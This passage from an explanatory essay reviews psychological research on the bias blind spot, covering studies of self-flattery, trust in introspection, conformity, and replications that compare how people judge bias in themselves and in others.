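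The students were one another's peers, so their answers about themselves show what their peers would actually say. In this sense, the error is in the view of others. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Lyu, Ho and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 800 Americans and 799 Britons and again found that people overestimate the effect of payment (d = 0.59 and 0.57). Both samples also overestimated how much being a smoker shapes a person's opinions on smoking policy (d = 0.75 and 0.84). In the original work, students likewise assumed that their peers' opinions about a campus ban on beer kegs would depend on whether the ban affected their social lives, but the students' own opinions did not depend on this.

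Unlike the daffodil study, this research measured intentions and opinions, which people may report in a flattering way. Experimental History points out that only about 3 percent of people donate blood. The comparison is rough, because that figure counts people who actually give blood, not people who would agree to if asked. But 63 percent is clearly far too high as a prediction of what people do. The students' estimate of 32 percent for their peers is also too high, even though it looks cynical next to what the peers said.

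The students may still have been wrong about how much payment affects others. A meta-analysis cited in the same newsletter found "no conclusive effect" of paying people to give blood, although the studies it pooled were not very good. If payment does little, the students were closer to the truth about its effect on themselves than about its effect on others, even though they exaggerated their own generosity.

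Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999) found that married people overestimate how self-serving each other's claims are. This is better evidence that people are too cynical about others, because the objection about flattering self-reports has less force when the behaviour being studied is what people claim. But the finding doesn't show that people see their own claims accurately.

Pronin and colleagues cite a similar result for the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances. Leaf Van Boven, Akiko Kamada and Thomas Gilovich (1999) found that people exaggerate how much others make this error. In experiments that Pronin describes, people who gave speeches defending an assigned opinion expected a listener to take it for their real opinion, even though the listener knew it was assigned.

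### The effect of repetition

The strongest test would take a bias that people rarely notice and compare its actual size with people's predictions for themselves and for others. Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2023) did this in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, using the truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more readily after seeing it before. Repetition is sometimes a reasonable clue to truth, so the effect may not always be a bias, but researchers can still test whether people predict its size correctly.

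In the first experiment, 130 people imagined a study in which they would read 20 trivia statements, such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are in Bolivia," and later judge those and 20 new ones as true or false. They estimated what percentage of the repeated and of the new statements they would call true, and what percentage another participant would. Overall, they expected 57.8 percent for repeated statements and 47.2 percent for new ones. They expected repetition to affect the other person more, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.054). The researchers required a p-value below 0.0294 instead of the usual 0.05 because they had planned to look at the data halfway through and stop if the result was clear.

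The second experiment used absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square, because no one could defend repetition as a sensible clue to their truth. This time the 130 participants expected repetition to have almost no effect overall, although earlier experiments had found an effect even for such statements. The difference between self and others was again in the expected direction, with a p-value of 0.030. This is significant by the usual standard but just missed the stricter one that Mattavelli and colleagues had set. Accounting for the order of the questions gave a p-value of 0.027, which would have met the stricter standard. A result that depends on such small choices is inconclusive. The Bayesian analyses, which weigh the evidence for a difference against the evidence for none, were also inconclusive in both experiments.

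The third experiment returned to ordinary trivia, with 203 people who completed two sessions. In the first, they made the same forecasts. Two days later they took the real test, reading 20 statements and then judging those and 20 new ones. They had expected repetition to influence other people more than themselves, and this time the difference was clear (d = 0.27). But the real effect was larger than either forecast, by d = 0.41 for forecasts about oneself and d = 0.31 for forecasts about others.

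People therefore underestimated everyone's bias, especially their own, just as students had overestimated everyone's generosity, especially their own. The evidence that people underestimated their own bias more than others' is weaker than the evidence that they underestimated both. The difference was significant when the researchers compared people with the average of all the other participants (p = 0.016), but not when they repeatedly paired each person with a random other participant (p = 0.054).

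How much each person expected repetition to sway them had almost no connection with how much it did (a correlation of 0.05). The size of a person's blind spot was also almost unrelated to how much repetition swayed them (0.01).

Mattavelli and colleagues then checked whether people had adjusted one answer to contrast with the other. They combined the three experiments and kept only the first answer from each of the 463 participants, so that nobody was comparing themselves with anyone else. People asked about themselves expected repetition to raise the share of statements called true by 4.07 points, while those asked about another person expected a rise of 13.03 points. The difference is large, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

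### Which error is larger

When both are compared with what people actually do, the view of oneself is usually less accurate than the view of others. People overestimate their own good deeds and underestimate how much a group, a savings service or repetition influences them. Their predictions about others are more accurate, and the wrong ones are more often too kind than too harsh. The evidence is strongest for the influence of situations, which researchers could measure directly. It is weaker for the self-serving judgements in the two Stanford experiments, because no one knew what an unbiased answer would have been.

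People are more likely to misjudge others when they guess at motives, especially how much other people care about money, advantage or credit. Part of this apparent cynicism may come from comparing the guesses with flattering self-reports, but the results for married couples suggest that some of it is real. A person can also misjudge both themselves and others. The students in the blood donation study probably exaggerated both their own willingness to donate and how much money influences other people.

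When people in a survey rate others as more self-interested than themselves, the gap may come as much from suspicion of other people as from self-flattery. For an influence that people don't notice, such as repetition, the forecasts suggest that people underestimate its effect on others as well as on themselves.

The pattern changes again for private feelings. Dunning notes that people see their own doubts and anxieties but not other people's, so they often consider themselves shyer, more self-critical and more indecisive than others. College students who were uneasy about heavy drinking did not realise that their peers felt the same, and went along with the crowd. Pronin and colleagues had predicted something similar for envy and self-doubt, which people notice in themselves but seldom mention. In these cases people judge themselves too harshly compared with others because they don't see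 how common their failings are.

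## Is it only self-flattery?

The simplest explanation for the blind spot is vanity. People who want to think well of themselves deny their faults, including bias. Psychologists call this motive self-enhancement. If it were the only cause, the blind spot would be just another example of the better-than-average effect.

If the blind spot is only self-flattery, the size of the gap should depend on how bad a bias looks. People should say they are much less prone than others to blaming victims, but little or no less prone to trusting strangers too readily, which is a fairly likeable failing. It shouldn't matter whether they can notice the bias in themselves.

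Pronin and colleagues expected the gap between the bias people see in themselves and the bias they see in others to depend largely on how hard a bias is to notice in oneself. The gap should mostly vanish for failings that are obvious to the person who has them. Someone who puts off a task knows that she is doing so, but someone who overrates a colleague's work because he is good-looking just thinks the work is good.

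### The airport survey

To test the two predictions against each other, Pronin and colleagues needed biases that varied in both respects. They took the eleven items from their second survey and added seven more, several of them fairly benign, such as overrating one's friends' abilities and trusting borrowers to return things. They gave the survey to 76 people waiting for flights at San Francisco International Airport, each of whom answered nine of the eighteen items and was paid with a lottery ticket.

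For each item, travellers first rated how widespread the tendency was among that day's travellers. They then rated their own susceptibility compared with the average traveller, from 1 to 9, where 5 meant "same". The gap is 5 minus this second rating.

Six social psychology students rated how negatively each tendency reflects on a person who shows it, and how aware that person eventually becomes of having shown it. Pronin and colleagues set aside procrastination and fear of public speaking, which are not biases, and split the remaining 16 items in half by each rating.

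| Half of the 16 biases | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Harder to notice | 0.53 |
| Easier to notice | 0.04 |
| More undesirable | 0.61 |
| Less undesirable | −0.05 |

Both predictions were right. Travellers saw themselves as less biased than others on the undesirable biases and on the ones that are hard to notice, but saw almost no difference on the rest. They rated the seven new biases as nearly as common among other travellers as the original eight (5.66 against 5.89), so they were not simply treating the milder tendencies as rare.

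Across the 16 biases, the gap was larger for biases rated more undesirable (r = 0.70) and smaller for those rated easier to notice (r = −0.42), though the second correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The judges also tended to rate the more undesirable biases as harder to notice (r = 0.49), so a gap caused entirely by one of these properties would also correlate with the other.

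Pronin and colleagues tried to separate statistically the effects of a bias being undesirable and being hard to notice, but gave up. The two usually went together, so any separation would have rested largely on a few exceptions. They name three exceptions in the main text but only two in a footnote. One was the gambler's fallacy, the failure to see that each bet is independent of the last, which the judges considered undesirable but easy to notice. Another was taking charitable donations at face value, which the judges considered harmless but hard to notice.

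The three published correlations still allow a rough calculation. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things would be related if a third were held constant. With noticeability held constant, the correlation between the gap and undesirability is

(0.70 − 0.42 × 0.49) / √[(1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.49²)] ≈ 0.62

With undesirability held constant, the correlation between the gap and being hard to notice is

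(0.42 − 0.70 × 0.49) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.49²)] ≈ 0.12

This favours vanity as the explanation. When each factor is controlled for the other, undesirability keeps most of its correlation with the gap, while difficulty of noticing loses nearly all of it. But with only 16 biases, the remaining 0.12 for difficulty of noticing is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. The airport survey gives no good reason to think that difficulty of noticing matters once undesirability is taken into account, but it doesn't rule it out.

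Pronin and colleagues regarded the overlap as a clue to how the blind spot works. In their view, people who know they have a shameful failing try to get rid of it. If they can't, they decide that everyone has it and that it is forgivable. The shameful failings that remain would then mostly be ones people can't see in themselves.

This is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Alternatively, the judges may simply have been reluctant to say that people knowingly do shameful things, in which case the overlap reflects their charity rather than how failings develop.

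### Failings that people notice

Another way to test the vanity explanation is to ask about failings that people can hardly miss. Pronin and colleagues included three of these in their second survey: procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy. A person with stage fright, for instance, feels it at the time. If vanity makes people deny every failing, they should deny these too.

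The 30 Stanford students rated themselves 5.68 on the three shortcomings and their average classmate 5.05. They thought themselves slightly worse than their peers, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The same students had claimed to be better than their peers on the eight biases. Pronin and colleagues took this contrast as evidence that the wish to look good could not by itself explain the blind spot.

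Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this test in all three of their samples. The table compares the gaps for shortcomings with those for biases, in points on the nine-point scale.

| Sample | Gap for biases | Gap for shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Stanford students (2002) | 0.80 | −0.63 |
| 45 Hong Kong students | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 303 US online workers | 1.15 | 0.52 |
| 621 US online workers | 1.80 | 0.73 |

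This time people did claim to have fewer shortcomings than others. The pooled effect was d = 0.34, about a third the size of the effect for biases (d = 1.00). It was significant in both American samples but not among the Hong Kong students.

Chandrashekar and colleagues think the original study was probably too small to detect the gap. That can't be the whole reason, because the Stanford result was in the opposite direction. They calculate that the original data are compatible with a gap of at most about d = 0.10 in the usual direction, well below 0.34. The comparison group may also be part of the reason, since the Stanford students rated classmates and the largest sample rated the average American.

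The replication contradicts the strong version of the original argument, that people make no flattering comparison when they can see their own failing. The evidence still supports a weaker version, in which the gap is larger for biases than for shortcomings that people notice. That difference is clear in both American samples and marginal in the Hong Kong one (p = 0.055).

But the weaker version is much less of a problem for the vanity explanation. Stage fright is not very shameful, and the airport judges rated the planning fallacy among the less undesirable biases. If people defend themselves most against the worst accusations, they should defend themselves less against these.

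Evidence also limits how far people can flatter themselves. A student who has not started an essay due tomorrow can't easily tell herself that she never procrastinates, however much she would like to. The gap would therefore shrink for noticeable failings even if the wish to look good were its only cause. The test with shortcomings would then fit both accounts, so it can't show which is right.

### Making the same bias look good

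A cleaner test keeps the bias the same and changes how good it looks. In *Motivated bias blind spot*, Cruz and Mata (2025) described a bias to some people by its positive outcomes and to others by its negative consequences. People who read the positive description reported a smaller blind spot. The description shouldn't change how hard the bias is to notice, so this is the best evidence that the wish to look good causes part of the gap.

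The gap got smaller but did not disappear. According to a summary that Cruz (2025) reposted on social media, people who hear that a bias is good still think they have it less than others do, and they may consider themselves equal to others only when they see the bias as very desirable. This fits the airport survey, which found no gap for a group of biases that included several near-virtues, such as trusting strangers. The remaining gap could have another cause, or it could still be vanity, since one favorable description may not undo a lifetime of hearing that bias is bad.

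In a second study, Cruz and Mata found that the more desirable a person rated a bias, the smaller the blind spot they showed for it. That result is harder to interpret, because recognizing a bias in oneself may make it seem more desirable. Someone who already knows that she tends to overrate her friends might decide that doing so is nice. Pronin and colleagues had similarly suggested that people come to excuse the failings they can't deny.

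People will admit to some biases that make them look good. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked 700 Americans about tipping. Some read a summary of a study that found Black people tipped less on average than white people, and others read about a study that found no difference. In the first group, 53 percent believed the study, compared with 70 percent in the second. Everyone then rated how much their own belief had depended on whether it would be disrespectful to form beliefs about people based on their race, and how much the other participants' beliefs had depended on this.

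People who had read about a difference and rejected it did not show the blind spot. They rated the influence of this concern at about 4.5 for themselves and 4.6 for others, while those who had accepted the finding rated it at 3.6 for themselves and 4.7 for others. The gap was also larger for wishful thinking, which has no moral excuse, than for respect.

The people who rejected the finding said that a concern for respect had swayed them, and it most likely had. They may not have been ashamed of this. In an earlier experiment by Cusimano and Lombrozo with 1,070 people, 74 percent said that such a concern had influenced their judgement of a study by the right amount.

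This shows that people can admit a bias they approve of. But like the airport survey, it doesn't show that approval alone made the difference, because a moral scruple is also easy to notice. People who reject a finding because it seems disrespectful may well have consciously thought so, while nobody thinks "I prefer this number because I have just seen a similar one".

People might deny bias only because researchers ask about it so bluntly, since being asked how biased you are may feel like an accusation. *Bias in bias recognition* (2020) therefore asked people to predict what they themselves, or others, would think, feel and do in particular situations where earlier beliefs or social stigma might sway them. People still expected these influences to affect others more than themselves.

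The gap was also larger among people who believed strongly that such biases exist. Defensiveness about the questions can't easily explain this. It seems more likely that people have a theory of how bias works and apply it to everyone but themselves. That doesn't explain why they exempt themselves, and vanity is one possible reason.

### Vanity without a blind spot

The wish to look good is not enough to produce a blind spot, because small children have that wish and know that bias is bad, yet do not show one. Hagá and colleagues measured self-flattery by asking American children how nice, smart, lazy and annoying they were compared with other children. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers mean better than others, five-year-olds averaged 0.70, eight-year-olds 0.51 and eleven-year-olds 0.28. A second group, who rated their running, drawing and bossiness, showed the same decline.

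Self-flattery fell with age over the same years that the blind spot appeared in the researchers' running study. The five-year-olds had the highest opinion of themselves but no blind spot. In another experiment, even the youngest children also understood that unbiased behaviour is better than biased behaviour.

The groups were small, but the result is hard to explain by vanity alone. Vanity may still play a part, because a five-year-old who thinks nobody is biased has no one to feel superior to. But people can flatter themselves about bias only if they believe that others are biased, and the wish to look good doesn't give them that belief.

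Chandrashekar and colleagues linked the blind spot in adults to belief in free will rather than to vanity as such. In their American samples, people who believed more strongly that they themselves act freely had slightly larger blind spots. The correlations were about 0.17 to 0.22, which would account for only 3 to 5 percent of the differences in blind spot size between people. Believing that people in general have free will was much more weakly linked to the blind spot.

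The gap for shortcomings had similar correlations with belief in free will (0.16 to 0.24), mostly because believers rated themselves as having fewer shortcomings. They rated other people's shortcomings about the same as everyone else did.

This could be vanity, since it is flattering to believe that one is in command of oneself. But a person who thinks she freely chooses her judgements also has a reason to doubt that hidden influences shape them, whether or not the thought pleases her. The data are only correlations, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

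### How much the motive explains

None of these studies measured how much of the gap comes from the wish to look good, but the replication that also measured shortcomings allows a crude estimate. In its three samples, the gap for shortcomings was 39 to 45 percent of the gap for biases. If the gap for shortcomings is all self-flattery, and people flatter themselves about biases to the same degree, then self-flattery accounts for about two fifths of the blind spot.

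Both assumptions are doubtful. Biases look worse than stage fright and are easier to deny, so people probably flatter themselves more about them, which would raise the estimate. But part of the gap for shortcomings may come from a low opinion of the average American rather than vanity, which would lower the estimate. The three shortcomings also don't measure a single thing very well. In the largest sample, answers to them were only loosely related (a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.5, compared with 0.79 for the biases).

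Self-flattery may explain about half of the average gap, but this is a guess, and the true share could be much higher or lower. The case for self-flattery is stronger as an explanation of why people have a larger blind spot for some biases than for others. In the airport data, a bias's undesirability is the best predictor of the size of its blind spot, and Cruz and Mata's experiment supports a causal link.

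Pronin and colleagues thought that people want to see themselves in a good light and generally succeed. In their view this motive matters, but it doesn't deserve "sovereign status" among the explanations. That still seems right, although their own evidence for it was weaker than they believed. Better evidence came later from the five-year-olds and from Cruz and Mata, who found that a gap remained even when they made a bias sound like a good thing.

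## Trust in introspection

Besides vanity, the blind spot may come from the fact that people look for bias in themselves and in others in different places.

A doctor who has accepted a drug company's gifts might check whether they influenced him by thinking back to when he prescribed its drug. He remembers comparing side effects and prices, and he doesn't remember wanting to please the sales representative, so he concludes that he was fair. When he wonders about a colleague, he has no such memories to consult. He knows that she took the gifts, that she often prescribes the company's drug and that people tend to return favours, so he concludes that she was probably biased.

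Most biases operate without the person noticing, so the doctor would probably find no sign of bias in his own mind whether or not the gifts had influenced him. He may even find evidence in his favour. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) point out in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* that people remember their efforts to be fair, so they may believe that they decided in spite of their interests.

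The introspection illusion is the mistake of giving too much weight to one's own thoughts and motives as evidence about the causes of one's judgements. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross described it in 2004 as a source of the blind spot. *The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) divides it into four parts. People rely heavily on introspection to judge themselves. When judging others, they rely much less on the thoughts those people report. They pay attention to other people's behaviour and neglect their own. They also value their own thoughts more than other people's, even when they have access to both. Without this last part, the blind spot might arise simply because people can't see into each other's minds.

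Introspection does reveal some biases. Ehrlinger and colleagues give the example of someone who loses a coin flip and proposes best of three, knowing that he would not have done so if he had won.

### What an empty search is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 judgements like the doctor's are biased, and that people feel no biased motive in 95 percent of the biased judgements and 99 percent of the unbiased ones.

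| | Biased | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motive felt | 570 | 396 | 966 |
| Motive felt | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| All judgements | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

When the doctor searches his mind and finds no motive, the chance that he was biased falls only from 60 percent to about 59 percent (570 / 966).

Now suppose the doctor believes that a biased person would feel no motive only 20 percent of the time. He would then expect 120 of the 600 biased judgements to involve no felt motive, not 570, and would put his own chance of bias at 120 / (120 + 396), or about 23 percent. He has searched honestly and reported correctly what he found, but he overestimates how strongly the absence of a felt motive counts as evidence against bias.

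Introspection can still be informative in this example. If the doctor noticed a biased motive, the chance that he was biased would rise to 30 / 34, or 88 percent. But he would notice one in only 34 of 1,000 cases.

Behaviour can be better evidence of bias than introspection. Suppose that biased doctors prescribe the company's drug 80 percent of the time and unbiased doctors 50 percent. If all the doctor knows about his colleague is that she took the gifts and prescribed the drug, he should put her chance of bias at 480 / (480 + 200), or about 71 percent. He may have prescribed the same drug, yet he arrives at 23 percent for himself and 71 percent for her, without vanity affecting the calculation.

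### Attention to behaviour

Experiments have tested whether people weigh the evidence this way. In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007), 27 people took the supposed test of social intelligence from the 2002 experiment, but this time the experimenters told everyone they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was valid, rated its validity, and then judged how far their score had biased that rating. Observers who saw the score and the rating judged the test-takers to be more biased than the test-takers judged themselves to be.

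The observers relied on behaviour. The more harshly a test-taker had judged the test, the more bias the observers saw. The test-takers' ratings of their own bias had little to do with how harsh they had been. Pronin and Kugler found the same pattern in a study where 32 people compared their own traits with the average person's.

Ehrlinger and colleagues made a similar comparison with Cornell students in two experiments. In the first, with 99 students, some predicted how likely they were, compared with other students, to experience six events, such as receiving an attractive job offer or developing lung cancer. Others saw a fellow student's predictions. Both groups then judged how much wishful thinking had affected the predictions. The second experiment, with 127 students, used ratings of traits such as intelligence and likability. In both, the researchers measured how much each set of answers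 differed from what students expected a typical student to say.

The table gives the correlation between possible signs of bias in someone's answers and the amount of bias people saw.

| Experiment | Possible sign of bias | Judging others | Judging oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and Kugler, test | Harsh view of the test after a low score | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Pronin and Kugler, traits | Rating oneself far above average | 0.34 | 0.09 |
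| Ehrlinger and colleagues, forecasts | Unusual forecasts | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Ehrlinger and colleagues, traits | Unusual trait ratings | 0.39 | 0.09 |

Each comparison is weak on its own. With 27 test-takers, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the test-takers may have attended to behaviour as much as the observers did. But all four differences go in the same direction. If each experiment had about as many observers as people judging themselves, a rough pooling of the four gives a difference that would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times.

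The observers may have been wrong. Everyone in the test experiment got a low score, so a harsh rating could have been a fair opinion of a bad test. The correlations show what evidence people used to judge bias, but not whether their judgments were correct.

People also report using different evidence to judge themselves and others. In Ehrlinger and colleagues' second experiment, students rated how much they had tried to get inside the person's head and how much they had considered how people tend to behave. On a nine-point scale, those judging themselves rated introspection 5.38 and general ideas about behaviour 4.60, while those judging someone else gave ratings of 4.39 and 5.74. Pronin and Kugler found a similar reversal. Their participants also thought that someone judging them would learn more from getting inside their heads than from looking at their behaviour, but they thought the opposite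 about judging a peer.

### Hearing another person's thoughts

Pronin and Kugler tested whether observers rely on behaviour only because they don't know what other people are thinking. In both of their experiments, half the observers heard what the people they were judging had said while thinking aloud. These observers saw about as much bias as those who hadn't heard the thoughts, and more than the people saw in themselves.

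Only 3 of the 27 test-takers and 1 of the 32 people rating their traits showed any awareness in their thoughts that they might be biased. Observers might have suspected these participants of hiding something, so the researchers asked new groups whether the accounts were accurate, understandable and genuine. A large majority said they were, and leaving out the suspect accounts did not change the results.

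The observers' reaction makes sense. If bias is mostly unconscious, a sincere account that mentions no biased motive is weak evidence that the person was unbiased. People make a mistake when they find no biased motive in themselves and treat that as much stronger evidence.

But hearing someone's thoughts differs from having them. Pronin's chapter quotes William James, who wrote in 1890 that one's own thoughts have a "warmth and intimacy" that other people's lack. The experiments can't show whether people trust their own thoughts because the thoughts are theirs or because they experience them so directly. Either way, the doctor's colleagues are unlikely to change their minds when he explains how carefully he chose the drug.

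### What counts as bias

People may even define bias differently for themselves than for others. Pronin and Kugler described several situations to students and asked what it might mean to be biased in each. In one, a roulette wheel has landed on red four times in a row. Students could choose a definition based on thoughts (thinking that black must be due) or one based on behaviour (placing a large bet on black). When the gambler was "you", 68 percent chose the definition based on thoughts, compared with 42 percent when the gambler was called Linda.

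Pronin, Berger and Molouki found almost the same split for conformity, with 92 Stanford students. In one situation, friends at a restaurant order the Caesar salad, and students chose whether conforming meant considering the salad or actually ordering it. Across three such situations, they chose the thought over the action 63 percent of the time when judging themselves and 38 percent when judging someone else. The result is odd, because a person who considers the salad but orders something else has not conformed in the ordinary sense.

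Some of this difference may come from the wording. Readers are more likely to imagine having the thoughts when the story is about "you", and to imagine watching Linda when it is about her. The students may have picked the ending that suited the story rather than the one that matched a definition they would defend.

### Biased in general, but not this time

People can search their memory of a judgement they have just made in a way that they can't search their judgements in general. If they trust introspection, they should therefore be more willing to admit that they are sometimes biased than to admit bias in a particular case.

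Ehrlinger and colleagues tested this in the same two experiments. Some students judged the bias in the predictions or trait ratings they had just made, and others judged the bias in the kind they would generally make. Two other groups judged another student's actual answers or the kind other students would make. In both experiments, students saw the least bias in the answers they had just given. Students who judged their own actual trait ratings also reported more introspection than those who judged the kind they might make (5.90 against 4.88).

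This supports the theory less than it seems to. Students saw less bias in their own answers than in other people's, and less in actual answers than in general ones, but the researchers reported no interaction between these two differences. Their main test compared students' own actual answers with the other three groups combined. The result would be significant even if the two differences had unrelated causes. Students who had just given an answer also had a reason to defend it.

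The planning fallacy is an example of misplaced trust in introspection. People admitted to it in the 2002 surveys, yet people still trust their plans. Buehler and colleagues (1994), whose work Pronin's chapter describes, asked students how quickly they would finish projects such as an honours thesis. The actual finishing dates showed that the students were too optimistic, because they relied on their good intentions and didn't consider how long such work had taken before. They were more accurate about other people. When the researchers told them to consider their past behaviour, their forecasts improved.

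### When the search finds something

If people trust introspection, they should admit bias when they notice a sign of it, even a misleading one. Pronin's chapter reports an experiment at a selective American university, where researchers told students about a supposed plan to deduct 20 percent from the admissions scores of applicants from the Northeast. Ninety-one percent of the students opposed the plan, and those from the Northeast opposed it no more than the rest. But the plan irritated the Northeasterners, who took their irritation as a sign of bias.

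The researchers printed the materials on purple paper and told some of the students that others had found the colour irritating. Northeasterners who could blame the paper for any irritation they felt rated themselves as less biased than those who could not. The remark made no difference to students from elsewhere.

This experiment changed how people interpreted a feeling while keeping the policy the same, so it is good evidence that people use their feelings to judge their own bias. But it included only about 100 students, and its main results barely reached statistical significance. The Northeasterners' irritation also may not have been a sign of real bias, since they opposed the policy no more often than the others did. However, with 91 percent opposed, there was little room for a difference.

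Similarly, people usually think that advertisements influence others more than themselves. Gunther and Thorson (1992), cited in Pronin's chapter, found the opposite for advertisements that aroused strong emotion. People had noticed their own reaction, and said that these advertisements influenced them more than they influenced other people.

### Following the crowd

Conformity is a useful test case because, like many biases, it often happens without people noticing. *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep* (Pronin, Berger and Molouki, 2007) reports five studies of whether people think they conform less than others.

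One study involved 64 Stanford students. Half read three proposals for California, such as allowing larger cargo at the Port of Los Angeles, along with each political party's supposed position. Pilot testing had found that people did not associate the proposals with either party. The students in this half wrote down their thoughts as they read, then voted on the proposals and named their party. On average, they voted with their party on 2.38 of the 3 proposals, compared with the 1.5 expected by chance.

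Each of the other students read one voter's thoughts and votes. On a seven-point scale, the voters rated their party's influence on them at 3.97, while these observers rated it at 4.84. Both groups rated the same votes, so at least one group was wrong on average.

The researchers also counted the thoughts that suggested party influence, such as "The Democrats are usually right". Voters who wrote more of these rated themselves as more influenced by their party (r = 0.58). Observers read the same thoughts but seemed to ignore them (r = 0.06). This is some of the best evidence for the introspection account, because it doesn't depend on what people say about how they reached their judgements.

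It also suggests that the observers made a mistake. A thought about the party's position is a clue that the party influenced the voter, just as a felt motive is strong evidence in the invented example. The voters were right to use such thoughts when they had them, but wrong if they took the absence of such thoughts as proof of independence.

In another study, 44 Princeton students voted on 18 proposals after learning what a panel of fellow students supposedly thought. They agreed with the panel on 10.55 proposals on average, against 9 expected by chance. They then judged their own record and that of another participant, which the researchers had made up to show the same number of agreements. The students thought the panel had influenced the other person more than it had influenced them (3.61 against 3.07). They also remembered the other person agreeing with the panel more often (10.98 times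 against 9.91).

The students said they had given more weight to thoughts than to votes when judging themselves, but equal weight when judging the other person. That comparison is less informative because they could remember their own thoughts but had to guess the other person's.

Vanity could explain some of these results, since many people dislike being thought of as conformists. To test this, the researchers asked 40 iPod owners how much social influence had led them to buy one, compared with the average student. Half first read that social influence is good because it connects people, and the other half read that it is bad because it stops people thinking for themselves. Both groups rated themselves as less influenced than average, at 3.50 and 3.10 on a scale where 5 meant the same as average, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

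Plowman (2020), in *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?*, repeated this study with 287 students who owned iPhones. As in the original, the 146 who rated themselves said they were less influenced than the average student, but the effect was much smaller (d = 0.39, compared with about 1.0). Those who read that social influence was good rated themselves as slightly more influenced than those who read that it was bad, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.085).

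The other 141 students rated a close friend, and thought the friend was about as influenced as the average student. So people don't simply see any individual as less influenced than a group. The result also fits the introspection account, because people can't look into a friend's mind. But the students in the first 2002 survey couldn't look into their parents' minds either, yet they rated their parents about as unbiased as themselves.

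A further study compared the effects of vanity and awareness. Forty-four students compared themselves with the average student on 16 kinds of social influence, such as copying someone's gestures or dressing to fit in at a formal event. Four psychology students rated how desirable each influence was and how aware of it people would be. Participants more strongly denied being influenced when the influence was undesirable and when it was hard to notice. The two effects were about the same size, and each remained after the researchers controlled for the other.

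In the airport survey, by contrast, difficulty of noticing had almost no relationship with the gap once undesirability was held constant. The conformity study separated these two factors better, but its analysis tests only whether the result would hold for other students. With 16 examples of conformity and four raters, the study can't show that the result would hold for other kinds of influence.

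### Experience as insight or as bias

Introspection may also lead people to see a possible source of bias as an advantage. Ehrlinger and colleagues quote Senator Strom Thurmond, a supporter of medical research, who said he knew diabetes "first-hand" as the father of a daughter with the disease. A critic might say that his daughter's illness had biased him. Thurmond and the critic could both be right, since experience can inform people and also give them an interest in the outcome.

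After an Israeli-Palestinian truce collapsed in October 2000, the researchers surveyed 68 students at campus events about the conflict. They asked whether a personal connection to the Middle East was more likely to give someone an illuminating view or a biased one. Jewish, Arab and Muslim students rated either their own connection or that of someone on the other side. Each side thought the other's connection was more biasing than its own. Arab and Muslim students thought their own was more illuminating than biasing, while Jewish students' ratings of their own leaned neither way.

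The scale ran from "illuminating" to "biased", so students could not rate their background as both. They also cared enough about the conflict to attend an event about it.

In a final study, students judged a member of their own group instead of themselves. In one version, 79 students judged how ethnicity would affect a student's views on a proposal to stop considering ethnicity in admissions. In the other, 75 athletes judged how being on a varsity or an intramural team would affect a student's views on who should use a new weight room. The table uses a scale from −8 to 8, where positive numbers mean that ethnicity or team membership would help the student see the issue clearly and negative numbers mean that it would get in the way.

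| Students giving the rating | Someone from their own group | Someone from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| White students | 0.53 | −1.89 |
| Minority students | 2.86 | −2.40 |
| Varsity athletes | 2.41 | −4.22 |
| Intramural athletes | 0.90 | −2.14 |

All four groups thought that a connection helped their own side more than the other. Introspection can't explain this directly, because nobody can introspect on a fellow athlete's thoughts. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest that people use their own experience in place of the experience of someone in the same position.

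A simpler explanation is that people see insight in those who agree with them. A varsity athlete probably expects other varsity athletes to share his opinion about the weight room, and may think their experience gives them insight because it leads to the answer he thinks is right. The results fit both explanations, because people on the other side probably also disagreed with him.

### A larger test

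Mandel and colleagues tested the introspection account with the 404 people in their second experiment. Participants rated six biases and, for each one, reported how much they had tried to "get inside" their own or the average respondent's head and how much they had considered how people in general behave. The table compares their answers with those of the students Ehrlinger and colleagues tested.

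| Study and strategy | Judging oneself | Judging others |
|---|---|---|
| Ehrlinger and colleagues, introspection (1–9) | 5.38 | 4.39 |
| Ehrlinger and colleagues, general behaviour (1–9) | 4.60 | 5.74 |
| Mandel and colleagues, introspection (1–7) | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Mandel and colleagues, general behaviour (1–7) | 4.67 | 4.80 |

Mandel and colleagues' participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection even when judging themselves, so the study did not reproduce the switch to introspection for self-judgements. The preference for behaviour was slightly stronger when they judged others (partial eta squared of 0.021 for the interaction, or about 2 percent of the relevant variation). People who showed more of the predicted difference, relying on introspection more for themselves than for others, had a slightly larger blind spot. This correlation was only 0.11, and it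 was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for cognitive ability and open-minded thinking.

The choice of biases doesn't explain the different result, because two of the six, the self-serving bias and the halo effect, came from Pronin and Kugler's work, and there was no reversal for those either.

Differences in design might explain the discrepancy. Pronin and Kugler asked about "particular Harvard students", who are easier to imagine than an average survey respondent. Mandel and colleagues argue that asking about oneself and others in separate blocks kept the two sets of answers more separate than in earlier studies where the same people answered both. But Ehrlinger and colleagues asked one group about themselves and another about other people, so the reversal they found can't have come from people contrasting their two answers.

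Another difference is that Mandel and colleagues asked about general tendencies, while half of Ehrlinger and colleagues' participants judged specific answers. Students in Ehrlinger and colleagues' study reported more introspection when they were considering a specific judgement of their own. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pronin and Kugler's strategy questions were also about general descriptions of biases.

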